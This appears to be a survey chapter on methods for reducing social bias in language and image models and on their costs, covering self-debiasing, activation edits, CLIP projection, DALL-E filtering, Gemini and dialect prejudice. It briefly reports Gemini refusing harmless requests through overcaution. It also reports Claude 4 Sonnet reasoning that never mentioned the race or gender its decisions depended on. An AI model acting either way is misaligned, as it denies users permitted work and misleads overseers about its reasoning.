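Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, found that large language models can often recognise toxic text. The largest model they tested, with 11 billion weights, agreed with a commercial toxicity classifier 87% of the time, while the smallest did no better than chance. Self-debiasing uses this knowledge to steer the model's own writing. For each new word, it works as follows:

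1. The model calculates the probability $p(w)$ of every possible next word $w$ after the user's text.
2. The software puts a sentence in front of the text that invites bad behaviour, such as "The following text contains a threat", and the model calculates a second set of probabilities, $q(w)$.
3. The software subtracts the second from the first, $\Delta(w) = p(w) - q(w)$. A negative result means that the invitation made the word more likely.
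4. The software multiplies $p(w)$ by $e^{\lambda \Delta(w)}$ if $\Delta(w)$ is negative and leaves it alone otherwise, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose that the text is "My new neighbour is", that only three words can follow, and that $\lambda$ is 10. The invitation to be rude raises the probability of "stupid" from 0.2 to 0.6, so the software multiplies its original probability by $e^{-10 \times 0.4} = e^{-4}$, or about 0.018.

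| Next word | Ordinary probability | After the invitation | Difference | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| friendly | 50% | 20% | +0.3 | 62.2% |
| quiet | 30% | 20% | +0.1 | 37.3% |
| stupid | 20% | 60% | −0.4 | 0.5% |

"Friendly" is still five thirds as likely as "quiet", because the method changes only how likely suspect words are relative to the others. This is one reason for using such an indirect method. If a text opens by saying it is not racist, readers expect something related to race, and a language model is likely to continue accordingly. Models of that period also handled the word "not" badly.

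Schick and colleagues tested the method on the largest version of GPT-2, using 1,225 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The share of continuations with a given attribute, averaged over six attributes such as threats and profanity, fell from 39.4% to 28.8% with $\lambda$ at 10 and to 17.6% with $\lambda$ at 100. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 17.6 with $\lambda$ at 10 and to 21.4 with $\lambda$ at 100. Human raters found the attributes about half as often with $\lambda$ at 100 and rated the text slightly more fluent. Fine-tuning GPT-2 on 10,000 inoffensive documents reduced the average only to 32.8%, but combining it with the method at a $\lambda$ of 10 reduced it to 25.0%.

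The results for social bias were less consistent. On CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal is 50%, RoBERTa's preference for stereotyped sentences fell from 65.5% to 58.8%. But all three models tested got worse on sexual orientation, where the smaller BERT model's score rose from 67.9% to 77.4%. In some of these pairs, both sentences are prejudiced, one about gay men and one about straight men, so suppressing prejudice in general doesn't make the model prefer the less stereotyped one. RoBERTa improved more than BERT, perhaps because it was trained on more biased text and could recognise it better, which would fit Li and colleagues' later experiment with 4chan posts.

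Each extra attribute requires another calculation for every word. Suppressing six attributes takes seven calculations instead of one, so running the model with a long list of biases takes much more computation. However, users can choose which attributes to suppress. A crime novelist could suppress racism but not violence, which is the kind of flexibility called for in the survey.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

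A written instruction is much cheaper and works through any paid interface. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested such instructions on Claude 2.0, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan or offer a job, in which "yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, giving 9,450 questions.

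Their discrimination score compares the log odds of "yes", $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, with those for a 60-year-old white man. A score of +1 means the odds are about 2.7 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance of a loan to 73%, but a 90% chance only to 96%. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when the question gave only a name.

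Tamkin and colleagues found that a sentence or two in the prompt removed most of these differences. For instance, they told the model that discrimination is illegal, or asked it to consider how to avoid discriminating before it answered. This added a few dozen words to each query, plus any reasoning the model wrote. But the questions were short and contained little besides the facts needed for the decision.

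Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions against bias still worked in a more realistic setting. They took real CVs from information technology, changed the names to suggest a candidate's race and gender, and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four such instructions. In the simple version of the task, the open models they tested treated Black and White candidates almost equally, with gaps of less than about two percentage points.

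The team then added details that an employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The bias persisted after the team deleted every phrase about diversity from Meta's description, so those phrases were not the cause.

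Asking the commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In 63 cases where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, its written reasoning never mentioned either. An employer could therefore test an instruction, find no bias, add a sentence about the company and start to discriminate without noticing. These results cast doubt on Anthis and colleagues' suggestion that a capable model might one day follow a general instruction to be fair, although newer models may do better.

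### Editing the numbers inside the network

Karvonen and Marks compared the instructions with a change to the model's activations, the numbers that the network calculates as it reads. At each layer, they averaged the activations for two groups, such as men and women, and used the difference between the averages to find a direction $u$ that represents gender. They then calculated $b$, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. While the model runs, the software replaces each activation $v$ with

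$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

and does the same for race. If men average 4 along the gender direction and women average 2, the software moves every activation to 3 along it and leaves the rest of $v$ alone. Setting the value to 0 instead badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, presumably because 0 was far from anything they normally produce.

The instructions had failed, but the edit brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. This held even when the CV gave no name and only a college suggested the candidate's race. The team had found the directions using the short questions by Tamkin and colleagues, so the correction also worked on a very different kind of text. On MMLU, the test of academic and professional knowledge, Mistral Small lost 0.1 points and Gemma 2 lost 0.5, but the two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7. The tests covered only two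 racial groups and two genders, and the prompts lacked the detailed job descriptions that real employers use.

The edit adds almost no computation per query. If activations contain $d$ numbers, correcting two directions takes about $8d$ operations per token in each layer. A typical layer has about $12d^2$ weights and needs about $24d^2$ operations per token. When $d$ is 5,000, the edit therefore adds less than 0.01%.

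However, a customer with only paid access can't apply the edit, because the software needs access to the network's internals. The company that runs the model could apply it for everyone. The survey's objection to one-step training would then still apply, but less strongly, because the company could switch the edit off for particular customers.

### Examples and self-correction for tables of data

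Instructions can do more to reduce bias if the customer measures their effect and keeps revising them. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues gave language models rows from four public datasets as text and asked them to predict income, credit risk or insurance coverage. They aimed for demographic parity between men and women, which they measured by dividing the lower acceptance rate by the higher one. A ratio of 1 means parity.

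Simple instructions such as "Ignore sex completely when making predictions" helped some models, but none worked consistently for all models. The team then had a language model write 100 successive instructions, each time showing it how earlier ones had performed. They also added solved examples to the prompt, using people of the same gender who were similar to the person being assessed, and varied how many of these examples had a positive answer, separately for men and women. Finally, they asked larger models to make predictions for 40 people at once, compare the acceptance rates and change some answers if the gap exceeded 15 points.

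The table shows results for predicting income from census records. The last column gives the corresponding ratio for equalized odds.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 77% | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B, optimised instruction | 77% | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B, chosen examples | 76% | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary prompt | 83% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
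| Mistral 7B, optimised instruction | 81% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet, ordinary prompt | 79% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-correction | 73% | 0.98 | 0.74 |

These are large improvements in demographic parity, mostly with little loss of accuracy. Llama's equalized odds got worse as its demographic parity improved, a conflict that the theory predicts.

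The figures are probably too favourable, because Cherepanova and colleagues selected the best instructions and examples using demographic parity measured on the test data. Self-correction also made parity worse on the insurance dataset for both models tested with it. With self-correction, whether a person gets a loan can also depend on who else is in the same batch of 40.

The methods differ in cost. Optimising an instruction is a one-off expense, which comes to 100,000 queries if each of the 100 rounds requires predictions for 1,000 people. After that, the only added cost comes from the length of the final instruction. Adding examples lengthens every prompt for as long as the customer uses the method. Self-correction is cheaper for large models because one query handles many people. The team also tried learned prompts, like those Berg and colleagues trained for CLIP, but found them expensive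 to train and usually less accurate than written instructions.

### Removing a direction from a CLIP embedding

With models such as CLIP, users can correct the embedding of their text before comparing it with any images. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, started with a standard technique called projection. They embedded phrases that describe the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and put the results in the columns of a matrix $A$. The corrected version of an embedding $z$ is

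$$P_0 z, \quad \text{where} \quad P_0 = I - A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

This removes every part of $z$ that lies along the columns of $A$. With a single direction $a$ of length 1, the result is $z - (z \cdot a)\,a$.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for everything else. "Doctor" is (0.6, 0.8), "man" is (0.8, 0.6) and "woman" is (−0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives "doctor" a similarity of 0.96 to "man" and 0 to "woman". Removing the pure gender direction, (1, 0), turns "doctor" into (0, 0.8), which has a similarity of 0.48 to both.

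But nobody can look up the pure gender direction, and the embedding of "man" contains more than gender. If a developer removes the direction of "man" instead, "doctor" becomes (−0.17, 0.22). Its similarity is now 0 to "man" and 0.27 to "woman", so the bias has reversed, and most of the word's meaning is lost. Removing the directions of both "man" and "woman" would leave nothing of "doctor".

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the damage is smaller, but it still occurs. Chuang and colleagues searched a collection of faces with the same kind of neutral queries as Berg and colleagues. In the larger CLIP model, their skew score corresponds to the more common gender making up about 61% of the top 1,000 results before projection and 71% after it. They then added a calibration step, which shrinks any difference between pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor".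 This brought the figure back to 61%, the same as before projection. In the smaller model, projection reduced the majority from 61% to 58%, and calibration reduced it further to 55%.

The team also used calibration without the projection to correct the text that guides Stable Diffusion. For 20 occupations left out of the calibration, the more common gender's share of the pictures, calculated from human judgements, fell from about 83% to about 76%. With or without the projection, the method multiplies each text's embedding by a fixed matrix once. For an embedding of 768 numbers, this takes about 590,000 individual multiplications, a tiny fraction of the computation needed to produce the embedding.

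### Keeping part of the bias to keep the meaning

In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem with "man" by subtracting one group's embedding from another's. In the example, "man" minus "woman" is (1.6, 0), which points exactly along the gender direction. For each query, a language model writes several versions that mention each group, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor" for men. The method averages the embeddings for each group before subtracting.

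The method then removes only some of the bias. Let $m$ be the length of the part of the embedding along the gender direction and $n$ the length of the rest, with $m^2+n^2=1$. Complete removal would reduce the embedding's similarity to its original from 1 to $n$, a loss of $1-n$. Lian and colleagues choose the point at which the share of bias remaining equals the share of this maximum loss. The length of the gender part that remains is

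$$\alpha^* = \frac{E - n\sqrt{E^2 - m^2}}{E^2 + n^2}, \quad \text{where} \quad E = m + \frac{1-n}{m}$$

For "doctor", $m$ is 0.6 and $n$ is 0.8, so $\alpha^*$ is 0.24. About 40% of the gender part remains, and similarity falls by 0.08 instead of 0.20. "Doctor" is still closer to "man" than to "woman", but by 0.38 instead of 0.96.

The method comes with a guarantee about usefulness. If correction lowers an image's similarity to its original by $V_I$ and a text's by $V_T$, the match between image and text can't change by more than $\sqrt{2V_I}+\sqrt{2V_T}$. If both losses are 0.08, the limit is 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1, and a change that large could turn an excellent match into a poor one. The limit is lower when the gender part is small, but the guarantee concerns geometry, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly protect accuracy on any task.

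The measured results are more reassuring than the guarantee. In a search of captioned photographs, the right image appeared among the top five 90.4% of the time after correction, compared with 91.0% before correction and 84.4% with plain projection. The gender skew fell from 0.203 to 0.118. In Stable Diffusion, the correction reduced the average gender imbalance across 34 occupations about as much as projection did, from a split of roughly 84/16 to 78/22. It did better than projection when the user asked for a particular gender. Stable Diffusion then produced the right one 75% of the time, about as often as before correction, compared with 53% with projection.

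The correction takes little compute, but a language model has to write the variants for every new query. A shop with a fixed list of categories can generate them once, while a search engine that receives a new phrase each time may use more compute on the variants than on the search.

### Switching off features linked to groups

An and colleagues object that methods like these treat only the symptoms of bias and ignore how it spreads inside the model. Their alternative, DebiasLens, attaches a sparse autoencoder to CLIP. This small network converts each embedding into a list eight times as long, in which most entries are zero, then reconstructs the original embedding from it. Single entries in the list often correspond to recognisable features. The researchers looked for features that were active in at least 90% of the faces from one group but not in other groups, set the strongest to zero,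 and blended the reconstruction with the original embedding.

Applied to CLIP's text, the method reduced the skew for occupation queries from 0.335 to 0.162, equivalent to a majority falling from 70% to 59%. In InternVL2, a model that answers questions about images, it cut the share of questions with significantly different answers for men and women by 40% to 50%, but average general performance fell by 4 to 10 points. When the blend was 60% reconstruction, CLIP's image network still recognised 97.5% of the pictures in a simple test, but with reconstruction alone it recognised only 59.1%.

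Most of the improvement in gender skew probably came from passing the images through the autoencoder, not from finding where the model stores gender. When An and colleagues switched off random features in the image network as a control, the skew was 0.141, compared with 0.139 when they switched off the gender features. The age and race features did have clear effects of their own. The method leaves every original weight unchanged and mixes the uncorrected embedding back in, so it is open to much the same criticism as the methods it is meant to improve on.

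The autoencoder only has to be trained once, though the team needed faces labelled by group to find the features. It has about $16d^2$ weights, slightly more than an ordinary layer, so running it adds at most about a ninth to the computation in a network with 12 layers.

### A judge for every word

The method in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* needs only text, so paying customers can use it. A second model scores each word for fairness and fluency. In the most successful version, the second model also writes a critique of a word, for example that it assumes a surgeon is male, and the first model then generates another. Picking the best of several words worked much less well because small models tended to generate nearly the same word each time.

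On 100 English sentences with a missing word, criticism and revision raised GPT-4o-mini's fairness score from 0.52 to 0.92, where 1 is completely fair. When the model wrote 20 words freely, the score rose only from 0.46 to about 0.65, and three smaller models wrote much less fluently. The same model judged the text both during writing and in the final scoring, so it was partly grading its own corrections. After a sentence about a surgeon, the ordinary model wrote "him" and the corrected one wrote "her", which scored 1.00. A model that always wrote "her" would score just as well but have the opposite bias.

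For each word of free writing, revision required 1.08 calls to the writer and 1.15 to the judge, or 2.23 calls instead of one. The paper proposes a preliminary check that lets harmless words through, but with this version the check added more calls than it saved, raising the total to 2.72. Working word by word also means resending the earlier text with each call, unless the service stores it. For a 500-word answer, one call per word would send about 125,000 words in total.

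### When small costs overtake training

The cheapest of these methods for a customer to adopt is not necessarily the cheapest to keep using. By the usual estimates, fine-tuning a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes $6ND$ operations, and reading $k$ extra tokens with every query takes $2Nk$. The extra reading has cost as much as the fine-tuning after

$$Q = \frac{6ND}{2Nk} = \frac{3D}{k}$$

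queries, whatever the size of the model. An instruction of 100 tokens therefore catches up with fine-tuning on 100 million tokens after 3 million queries. A charity that sends 100 queries a day would take 82 years to reach that point, while a service with a million queries a day would take three days.

The same calculation applies to changes in pretraining. The table assumes a model with 10 billion weights and uses the FineWeb-Edu figures for filtering.

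| One-off alternative | Operations | Queries before a 100-token instruction costs as much |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | $6 \times 10^{18}$ | 3 million |
| Filtering 15 trillion tokens before pretraining | $3.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 1.65 billion |
| Repeating pretraining on 1.3 trillion tokens | $7.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 39 billion |

These totals leave out labelling, failed experiments and staff. They also overstate the computation needed for a fixed instruction, because software can store most of the calculation and reuse it for later queries. This saves little for methods that do extra computation on each word of the answer. Self-debiasing against six attributes adds about 1,800 token calculations to a 300-token answer, so its total computation exceeds that of the same fine-tuning run after only about 167,000 queries.

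The charity is right to prefer a prompt because it costs less. A prompt is less likely to be cheaper for the developer of a popular model, especially if the developer adds an instruction to every user's prompt, as some makers of image generators have done. At a billion queries a day, the 100-token instruction would take less than two days to exceed the cost of filtering the pretraining data, and 39 days to exceed the cost of repeating pretraining.

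## What released systems show

OpenAI and Google have both altered training data to correct bias in models they went on to release, and have also tried to correct bias later. Both have published accounts of this work, but companies choose what to publish and rarely run controlled comparisons. Outside researchers have tested chat models that developers had already trained to avoid prejudice.

### A filter that removed women from DALL-E 2's data

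OpenAI began previewing the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022. It had trained the model on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, after removing violent and sexual ones. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI built the filters. Staff began with a few hundred examples of each category, trained classifiers on them, and had people label more images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. They then set the classifiers to miss as little as possible, which meant accepting many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images were harmless.

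OpenAI's reason for filtering so strictly conflicts with the survey's advice. The company argued that a developer can always fine-tune a model to teach it something new, but that making it forget something is much harder.

The filters also increased gender bias. OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier image generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, while the filtered version drew almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original images may have shown women in sexualised ways more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased themselves.

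OpenAI measured how its filters had changed the data by counting words in the captions, which took a few minutes. The filters had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of the total afterwards. That shift seems too small to change generated images of executives from mostly male to almost all male. Perhaps the filters removed women from pictures of executives at a higher rate, or perhaps the generator magnified a small imbalance in its data.

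OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving the remaining images different weights. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets, to guess which dataset each image came from. The weight of an image is

$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

OpenAI illustrates the idea with a dataset of half cats and half dogs. A filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, so cats make up two thirds of what is left. The formula gives each dog a weight of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each cat a weight of 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the even split.

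The classifier has to be fairly weak. If it learned exactly which images the filter removes, it would give every remaining image the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a single layer on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not reproduce the filter's exact decisions.

With the weights applied, both words were within 1% of their original frequencies. OpenAI also fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model using the weights, and its pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. This method needs no labels for gender or race, so it avoids the most difficult requirement of rebalancing data. But it can work without labels only because it aims to match the original dataset, in which most of the executives were probably men. OpenAI called fixing that original bias a difficult social and technical problem and did not attempt it here.

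OpenAI was already reweighting data on this scale for DALL-E 2 in 2022, the year of the survey, but that does not show that the reweighting made the data fair. Removing data did not necessarily make the model worse. When OpenAI removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, people slightly preferred the pictures from a model trained on the remainder.

### Diversity added after training

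OpenAI soon added a correction at the time of use, which it announced in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (July 2022). The correction applied when a prompt described a person without giving a race or gender, such as "firefighter". Users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. At most about 8% of them can have said so before the change, since 12 times that share can't exceed 100%. The improvement was large, but reweighting the data had not been meant to solve this problem.

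OpenAI used both approaches again for the next version. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes loosening the broad filters for sexual and violent images and adding narrower ones for the worst material. This gave the model more training data and made it less biased against producing pictures of women.

Early testers of DALL-E 3 still got images of mostly young, White people, and of more women than men. OpenAI reports similar biases in DALL-E 2, so the looser filters were not necessarily the cause. It responded by changing how ChatGPT rewrites users' requests before passing them to the image generator. If a user asks for a portrait of a vet, ChatGPT can add details such as the vet's gender and ethnicity.

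Early versions of this correction also sometimes added people to scenes that should have had none, or gave human characteristics to non-human things. OpenAI concedes that its default mix of people may not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture".

A more thorough version did better in OpenAI's own testing. On an internal test of how well the rewritten prompts followed OpenAI's guidelines, the original instructions to ChatGPT scored 60.8 and improved instructions scored 64.0. Having a second language model rewrite the prompt again raised the score to 77.1. These scores are meaningful only relative to one another. OpenAI released the version that scored 64.0, citing speed, performance and user experience. Its choice shows that the burden of running a late correction can limit how much of it even a rich company uses.

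### Gemini's misplaced diversity

Google added image generation to its Gemini chat app in early February 2024. Three weeks later, it stopped the app from making pictures of people because some were inaccurate or offensive. *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), written by a senior vice president at Google, explains what went wrong.

Google tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would produce people of more than one ethnicity. It did not allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a person's race or a historical setting. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. An NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024) quotes a note to staff in which Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the bias and offence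 "completely unacceptable" and promised better testing before future launches.

Raghavan writes only that Google "tuned" the feature, which could mean changing the weights, the instructions or both. The feature used an existing image model, Imagen 2, so the episode is evidence about correcting a model after its initial training, but not about fine-tuning or prompting in particular.

This failure resembles the one the survey predicted for one-step training. Google chose one default for an unlimited variety of requests, and it suited only some of them. Making the choice after pretraining did not help, because Google still did not know what any user would ask for. Anthis and colleagues' objection that the relevance of race depends on context applies here too, since a request for a football player leaves race open but a request for a medieval English king mostly does not.

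Google could quickly switch off pictures of people while it worked on the problem, and because it had intervened after pretraining, it did not have to pretrain Imagen 2 again. If the error had been in the pretraining data, Google could still have disabled the feature, but repairing the model would probably have taken longer.

Training on balanced data might have avoided this error. A developer can break the link between men and engineering without changing any pictures of medieval kings, so a generator could learn to handle the two requests differently. Nobody has yet shown this with a generator. Baum and Villasenor (2024), writing for the Brookings Institution after the Gemini episode, left open whether better prompts would be enough or whether developers could address the lack of diversity in the training data directly.

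### SigLIP 2 and ten billion images

A year later, Google DeepMind released SigLIP 2 (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), a family of models that match images with text, like CLIP. Their training data came from WebLI, Google's collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion captions in 109 languages. The team filtered the data with the method from *CLIP the Bias*, which evens out the numbers of men and women and weakens the links between gender and occupation. They then trained each model on 40 billion examples, so many of the images must have appeared more than once.

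Parraga and colleagues considered re-curation too expensive for models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of instances. SigLIP 2's training data are at or beyond the top of that range. Tschannen and colleagues do not report what their filtering cost, but they treat filtering as a routine part of data preparation and describe it in only a few sentences.

The table compares SigLIP 2 with the original SigLIP at similar sizes. A representation bias of 35.5 means that SigLIP associated 85.5% of random images with "men" rather than "women". The income gap is the largest difference in accuracy between photographs from homes at different income levels.

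| Weights in the image network | Representation bias, SigLIP | Representation bias, SigLIP 2 | Income gap, SigLIP | Income gap, SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 million | 35.6 | 19.4 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| 303 million | 35.5 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 31.1 |
| 400 million | 33.3 | 7.4 | 30.5 | 29.7 |

For the model with 303 million weights, a score of 7.3 is equivalent to a split of about 57 to 43. None of the late corrections to CLIP's representation of gender achieved nearly as large a change in the searches for people, though those experiments measured a different bias.

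The income gap hardly changed, and gaps between regions of the world shrank little or not at all. There was no reason to expect balancing by gender to close either gap. Tschannen and colleagues also took a tenth of the training pairs from web pages in other languages to increase cultural diversity. Overall accuracy on the household photographs rose from 52.1% to 55.2% for the model with 303 million weights, but rich and poor homes seem to have gained about equally.

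SigLIP 2 was also better at ordinary tasks. At the same size, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.5% to 82.5%, and the share of captions the model matched to the correct image on its first choice rose from 51.2% to 54.7%. One exception was landmark recognition, where the 400-million-weight model's accuracy fell from 74.1% to 65.6%, although the 303-million-weight model's rose from 56.7% to 64.5%.

This does not isolate the effect of balancing, because Tschannen and colleagues changed much else. They trained the models to write captions and to locate objects in images. In the last fifth of training, they added tasks in which the model, given only part of an image, had to match its own representation of the whole. They also changed the mixture of languages and the tokenizer. Any of these changes could have raised accuracy and hidden a loss caused by balancing.

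The fall in representation bias is easier to attribute to the data, since none of the other changes targeted gender and balancing also reduced this bias in the earlier controlled experiments on CLIP. But the links between gender and occupation were harder to remove in those experiments, and Tschannen and colleagues do not report testing SigLIP 2 for them. The model could associate men with engineering almost as strongly as its predecessor did and still get the scores in the table.

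The smallest model improved much less than the others. A difference in training may explain this better than size does. Tschannen and colleagues observe that larger models tend to be less biased, but in the original SigLIP the models with 86 million and 303 million weights had almost the same score. The smallest models went through an extra stage of training on four billion examples, which software selected using a larger model that the team had fine-tuned on a separate, high-quality dataset. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had found that representation bias depends mainly on the data used last in training, so a final stage on data selected for quality could have undone part of the balancing. If so, developers who balance their pretraining data also need to check every later stage.

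Google DeepMind released the weights and kept the original SigLIP's design, so users can switch to the new model by swapping in its weights and tokenizer. They get the reduction in bias without labelling images or training anything. The survey suggested that the difficulty of making such models fair was probably one of the main reasons developers did not release them fully. Google has not released the WebLI images, so outsiders who use the model can't check or change how Google balanced it.

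### Dialect and hidden stereotypes

Developers of chat models rely heavily on training from human feedback, a form of preference training based on people's ratings of answers. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether this training removes racial prejudice or only its most obvious forms. They showed language models short texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like.

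The method comes from linguistics, where researchers play recordings of two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard English. In one pair, the tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and the translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They also compared unmatched tweets from Black and White users, because people who speak different dialects often write about different subjects.

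For the translated pairs, they measured how strongly a model linked an adjective $x$ with the dialect as

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(x \mid a_i)}{P(x \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is a tweet in African American English and $s_i$ is its translation. If a model always gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the original and 1% after the translation, the score is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A score of 0 means that the dialect makes no difference.

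The team tested 12 versions of five models. Only two of the 12, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had been trained with human feedback. When asked directly about African Americans, those two produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant". When given only text in African American English, their strongest associations were all negative, such as "lazy". Across all the models, associations with the dialect most closely matched the stereotypes that Americans reported in a 1933 survey. Tests with Appalachian English and with misspelt text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not explain this pattern.

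The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When defendants had been found guilty of murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of the first group to death and 22.8% of the second. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. The trials are artificial, since the tweets had nothing to do with any crime, and the percentages combine results from chat models and much older ones such as GPT-2. However, every model tested on convictions was biased in the same direction.

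To isolate the effect of training with human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had not received this training. They rated each model's strongest adjectives from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

| What the model had to go on | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The race of the group, stated openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| The dialect alone | −1.15 | −1.03 |

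The answers to open questions became much more favourable, but the small change for dialect could easily be due to chance. GPT-3.5 probably differs from GPT-3 in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Larger models likewise showed less open prejudice, but they showed more prejudice about dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to what developers look for. People who filter training data or rate answers can recognise open racism, but common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. This criticism applies equally to early and late correction. The web filters that Welbl and colleagues tested also reduced abuse but made models worse at African American English.

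An employer who uses a chat model to screen applicants' social media posts could therefore ask it about Black applicants, find nothing wrong, and still discriminate. Removing names and any mention of race would not prevent this.

### Word associations behind unbiased answers

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues found a similar gap with a different test. They tested GPT-4 and seven other chat models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. GPT-4 did very well on existing measures of bias. For example, it correctly declined to guess 98% of the time when a question did not contain enough information to answer.

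The test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair groups with ideas. A language model gets a list of words and has to write one of two group names after each. If the groups are girls and boys and the words are school subjects, the score is

$$\frac{\text{humanities given to girls}}{\text{all humanities}} + \frac{\text{sciences given to boys}}{\text{all sciences}} - 1$$

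A model that always follows the stereotype scores 1, one that always reverses it scores −1, and one that answers at random scores 0 on average. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024, first version) gives an example in which GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to girls and five of seven sciences to boys, for a score of 0.43. In another, GPT-4 wrote "black" after all eight unpleasant words and "white" after all eight pleasant ones, for a score of 1.

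Averaged across the eight models, the scores showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The models never refused this test, perhaps because a list of words doesn't look like a request to discriminate.

The scores for race may partly reflect unpleasant meanings of "black" and "dark" that have nothing to do with people, as in "a dark day". Bai and colleagues found weaker bias when they used African names instead of the word "black", which fits this explanation, although the names still produced some bias.

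In a second test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then decided which of two roles to give each. With Julia and Ben, a young married couple, GPT-4 tended to choose Julia to lead a workshop on weddings and Ben to lead one on management. It was also more likely to recommend a Black candidate for a secretary job and a White candidate for an executive job. The models refused about 20% of these requests. Their bias was weaker than in the word test but again appeared for 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

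This seems to contradict Karvonen and Marks, who found that chat models favoured Black candidates and women when deciding whom to interview. The two studies used different models and prompts, and they also posed different questions. Karvonen and Marks asked about one candidate at a time, while Bai and colleagues had the model compare two people and give each a different job. A model could recommend more Black candidates for interviews and still assign them secretarial jobs, so a company that tests only one kind of decision may miss a bias in the other or get its direction wrong.

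### Retests on newer models

Later studies have found the same associations in some newer models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026) used the word test with medical stereotypes and found an average score of 0.38. DeepSeek-Chat scored 0.47 and ChatGPT-4o scored 0.45, while the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. Bai and colleagues had also found stronger associations in larger models. A small model may score lower because it has learned less overall, including fewer stereotypes.

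Asking a model to reconsider its answer can help. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, when asked how its completed word test might be wrong, immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings. The model can therefore recognise the problem, but users would have to know to ask, and an automated hiring system would need to repeat the question for every candidate.

Many newer models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026) tested the effect of this in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They used 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias and ran each test 50 times per model.

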